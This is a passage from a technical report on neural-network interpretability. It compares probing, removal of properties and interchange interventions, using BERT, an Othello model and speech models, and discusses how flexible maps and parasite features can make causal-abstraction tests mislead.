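| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

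Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe finds but the output doesn't depend on. The probes beat guessing by about 25 points, yet removing the boundary information did not harm the output. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses this information in an earlier layer.

They also conclude that grammatical roles are important for predicting words, but this is harder to accept. Removing grammatical roles took out nearly all of the 768 directions, and random removal did almost as much damage. In another control, they gave the network the correct label as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Word accuracy returned to about 93% or more for every other property but only to 74% for grammatical roles, so removing them had also destroyed other information.

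Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal (p = 0.87). But six is a small sample, and raw accuracy overstates how well the probe for names works, since it barely beats always guessing the most common label. Ranking the properties by their margin over that baseline gives a rank correlation of 0.77 with the drop in word accuracy. Phrase boundaries are still an example of a property that is easy to decode but unimportant to the output, though the results don't show that decodability and importance are unrelated in general. *Probing via Prompting* removed properties differently, by switching off the 96 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads (the components that move information between words) that mattered most for each property. It also found that probe accuracy did not reflect importance.

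Removing a property can also show what the network uses it for. When BERT had to guess a hidden word from its context, removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In one sentence, its guess changed from "and" to "rotate". English has so few conjunctions that knowing the hidden word is one almost determines it, but thousands of nouns would remain as candidates for a hidden noun.

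### Swapping a value

A swap, or interchange intervention, lets researchers predict a particular new output, whereas with removal they can predict only that the output will get worse. They run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source. They then take the part of the source run's representation that should hold the quantity, copy it into the base run, and let the base run continue.

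Suppose the digit-sum network's base input is images of a 3 and a 2, and its source input is images of a 5 and a 4. Copying the first slot from the source should make the network add 5 and 2, so the intended output is 7. Before the swap, all five networks from the start of the report correctly output 5.

| Slot contents for images of 2, 3, 4, 5 | Head | Slots after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
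| 2, 3, 4, 5 | fixed adder | 5 and 2 | 7 |
| 4, 1, 3, 6 | fixed adder | 6 and 4 | 10 |
| 4, 1, 3, 6 | trained head that has learned this code | 6 and 4 | 7 |
| 4, 1, 5, 4 | fixed adder | 4 and 4 | 8 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | trained head that works from the images directly | 5 and 2 | 5 |

Only the two networks that use the slots as digits output 7. The researcher doesn't need to know the code, because the source run supplies the right value in the form the encoder uses. A single swap can give the intended output by luck. For example, with the shuffled code and the adder, putting a 2 next to a 3 gives 4 + 1 = 5, the correct sum. Researchers therefore try many pairs and report the share of swaps that give the intended output.

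Copying a slot works only if the quantity has a slot to itself. In the network that stores the sum and difference of a car's position and speed, a base with position 3 and speed 1 has the values 4 and 2, and a source with position 5 and speed 2 has the values 7 and 3. Copying only the first value into the base gives 7 and 2, which stand for position 4.5 and speed 2.5. To change only the position, the researcher has to convert both representations to position and speed, replace the base's position with the source's, and convert back. The result is 6 and 4, which stand for position 5 and speed 1.

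*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the general procedure as rotating both representations, swapping some of the new coordinates and rotating back:

$$z' = R^{-1}\big[(1-m)\odot Rz_{\text{base}}+m\odot Rz_{\text{source}}\big],$$

where $R$ is the rotation, $m$ is 1 for the coordinates to swap and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies number by number. When nobody knows the right rotation, a method called distributed alignment search learns it by gradient descent. It adjusts $R$ until the outputs after swaps match those of a proposed algorithm.

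### Editing the board in an Othello network

Probes and interventions gave consistent results in a well-known experiment with the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the lists of moves, not the rules or the board, but its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

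The probes were trained to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, only a little better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

To test whether the model uses this board, Li and colleagues changed one square at a time, for example from white to black. They kept the probe fixed and moved the representation in small steps until the probe reported the new board $B'$:

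$$z \leftarrow z-\alpha\,\frac{\partial\,\ell(p(z),B')}{\partial z},$$

where $p(z)$ is the probe's prediction, $\ell$ is its error and $\alpha$ is the step size. Editing one layer wasn't enough. In an example they show, the next layer restored the old colour, because it still had access to information from before the edit. They therefore repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth onwards.

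The edited model's top predictions should match the moves that are legal on the new board. Li and colleagues counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. On 1,000 boards that can occur in a game, the edited model averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 for its predictions before the edit. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The model can't have memorised the legal moves for boards that no game can reach, so this is strong evidence that it works out legal moves from its representation of the board.

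The linear probes' poor results depended on the labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a linear code for the board in the same model by labelling discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models and called their evidence considerably stronger. But it concerns what the models' features contain and how similar they are, so the edits remain better evidence that a model uses the board.

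### Emotion that speech models encode but hardly use

*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (Peng and Nuchged, August 2026) found a much larger gap between decoding and use. Peng and Nuchged asked five models whether a speaker sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral. Across two collections of recordings, the models answered correctly 47.4% of the time on average. A linear probe on the hidden state from which the model produces its answer was correct 75.2% of the time, on speakers it had not been trained on.

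A linear decoder given only the model's scores for the four options recovered about 10 of those 28 points. The remaining 18 required the hidden state, although part of that advantage may come from the probe having far more inputs.

The output layer computes the four scores from only four directions in the hidden state. Peng and Nuchged looked for emotion outside these directions, in a layer they had selected for each model, and a decoder limited to three outside directions was right between 48% and 95% of the time. They then paired recordings in which the same speaker says the same words with different emotions, and swapped four directions at a time:

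- Swapping the directions that the output layer reads changed the answer more often than swapping random directions in all ten combinations of model and collection, by 1.8 to 36.3 percentage points.
- Swapping the four outside directions that best revealed the emotion never raised the rate of changed answers by more than 2.1 points over random directions. It reliably moved answers towards the other recording's emotion in just one combination.

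In that combination, the outside directions had the most influence in a middle layer. Swapping them there raised the score of the other recording's emotion, but rarely enough to make it the top choice. An experiment that records only the final answer can therefore miss a weak effect. Peng and Nuchged also note that emotion might be spread over more than four directions or combined non-linearly, so their results put a limit only on the influence of the directions they chose, not on that of everything outside the output layer's reach.

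### Why an intervention can mislead

Removing a property depends on a probe to find it, and the probe may find something else. Suppose a layer stores two numbers, one for pedestrians and one for crossings, each 1 if the object is in the picture and −1 if it isn't. In the training pictures, the two always occur together, so a probe for pedestrians will probably weight both numbers equally. Removing the probe's direction turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), so a head that uses only the crossing gets worse, and the researcher wrongly concludes that it uses pedestrians. In a new picture with a pedestrian but no crossing, the removal leaves the representation (1, −1) unchanged, so the information about the pedestrian is still there.

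Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe is likely to use other features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Using the probe to remove the concept can then leave some of it behind and, in the worst case, destroy all the features the task needs.

Linear removal also misses information encoded non-linearly, such as the XOR of two stored bits, because a linear probe finds no direction to remove. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers and trained new probes on later layers. When the word was unmasked, those probes lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, so the later layers had rebuilt most of the missing information.

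*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) contains a good test of whether removal works. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the experiment removed information about the correct answer from their representations. Accuracy hardly changed, although it should have collapsed. The paper suggests that the representations hold many redundant copies of this information and that the procedure removed too few of them. The same explanation is possible when removing a less important property has no effect.

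Some networks have backup pathways. A head might use a second copy of a digit only when the first is missing, so removing either copy alone would change nothing. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which language models compensated for removed components.

An intervention can also produce a state that never occurs in the network's normal operation. For example, if a number is always 1 or −1 and removal sets it to 0, the head's response to 0 may reveal little about how the head normally works. Swaps are less prone to this problem because they copy values that a real input produced, but the combination of old and new values may still be one that no real input would produce.

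### Flexible maps can match almost any algorithm

If every swap gives the output that an algorithm predicts, researchers say that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network: a simpler description that responds to changes in the same way. The conclusion depends on the map that converts the representation before the swap. A rotation is a restrictive choice. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network, under five assumptions:

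- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital pictures can.
- Every layer gives different inputs different representations.
- Every layer has, for each possible output, some state that leads to it.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into its layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Because each representation identifies its input, a sufficiently flexible map can work like a lookup table. Regardless of how the network normally computes its answer, the map can arrange the coordinates so that each swap produces a state that the rest of the network turns into the required output.

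In one experiment, Pythia language models read that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and they had to name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm for this task has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. Flexible maps matched the models to this algorithm almost perfectly, even when the models had random parameters and couldn't do the task. But the match failed when the test sentences used names absent from the maps' training data.

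Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but reply that a match on known inputs is only a minimal condition. They argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network does with new inputs. A contrived map is unlikely to do that, and the failure on new names supports their argument. They also stress that the flexible maps were hard to learn in practice. But on a task about equal and unequal pairs, Sutter and colleagues had this difficulty with only one of the three algorithms they tested, and the maps for the other two reached nearly perfect accuracy.

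Allowing only linear maps is a natural safeguard, but the 2026 paper shows that these can mislead too. Suppose one number in a layer is −3 if a sentence is about a man and 3 if it is about a woman, and later layers don't use this number. A second number makes the next verb singular if it is negative and plural if it is positive. "The man next to the counter" gives (−3, −1), and the same phrase with "woman" gives (3, −1), so both continue with "is".

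Someone might wrongly propose that the subject's gender decides whether the verb is plural, and let a search choose which direction to swap. The search can pick the diagonal, which mixes the two coordinates. The sentences differ by (6, 0), which has a component of (3, 3) along the diagonal. The swap therefore turns (−3, −1) into (0, 2), and the man's verb becomes "are". The hypothesis passes the test even though the network never uses gender to choose the verb. Sutter and colleagues found such a feature in Pythia-1B and call it a parasite feature.

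The second example is more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and researchers had proposed that it stores whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the carry signal for 27 + 64 with the one for 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Such swaps worked on two directions found with a map slightly more flexible than a rotation. But removing both directions left accuracy at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% after removing two random ones. With similar maps, swapping the carry signal could also shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would never do.

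The removal result is good evidence that the model doesn't need those directions to do addition, though a backup pathway may have compensated for their loss. It also helps to combine the two methods, because a swap tests whether a direction can control the output, while removal tests whether the network depends on it.

Researchers still disagree about what makes such a feature spurious. Makelov and colleagues (2024) objected to swaps that work by using directions the later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that a genuine representation can overlap with such directions. Sutter and colleagues instead ask whether the two directions are related in the network's normal computation, which they admit is hard to define.

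These problems arise because the researcher searches for the part to swap. A designer who chose the slot before training can swap that slot directly, as in the digit-sum table, so there is no map to overfit.

### Training a network to pass the swaps

A designer can also make swaps part of the training. In interchange intervention training, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2022), the loss gains a term for the output after a swap:

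$$L(\hat y,y)+\lambda\,L(\hat y_{\text{swap}},\,y_{\text{swap}}).$$

Here $\hat y_{\text{swap}}$ is the network's output after the swap and $y_{\text{swap}}$ is the output the intended computation gives. In the digit example, training would penalise any output other than 7. A head that ignores the slots and works from the images still outputs 5, so the swap term can correct it, while ordinary digit labels can't. If the loss is zero for all swaps, the intended computation is a causal abstraction of the network.

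The method still needs labels, because the training program can't compute the target answer of 7 without the label 5 for the first source image. It also doesn't guarantee that a person can read the slots. Suppose the encoder adds one to every digit in the first slot and subtracts one in the second. The base then has slots 4 and 1, the source has 6 and 3, and swapping the first slot gives 6 + 1 = 7. Every sum and every such swap gives the right answer even though every slot is wrong by one. A designer who also needs readable slots has to add the ordinary concept loss or use the same encoder for both images.

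Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: solving a puzzle in which one of four handwritten digits determines which of the others to report, following written navigation instructions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The method gave better results than training on additional labels or additional data, and the networks matched the intended computation on more swaps.

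All three tasks have a known algorithm that gives the right output after any swap. For adding digits, it is a single line. For a self-driving car, the algorithm would have to determine how the planned path should change if a pedestrian from one street were standing in another.
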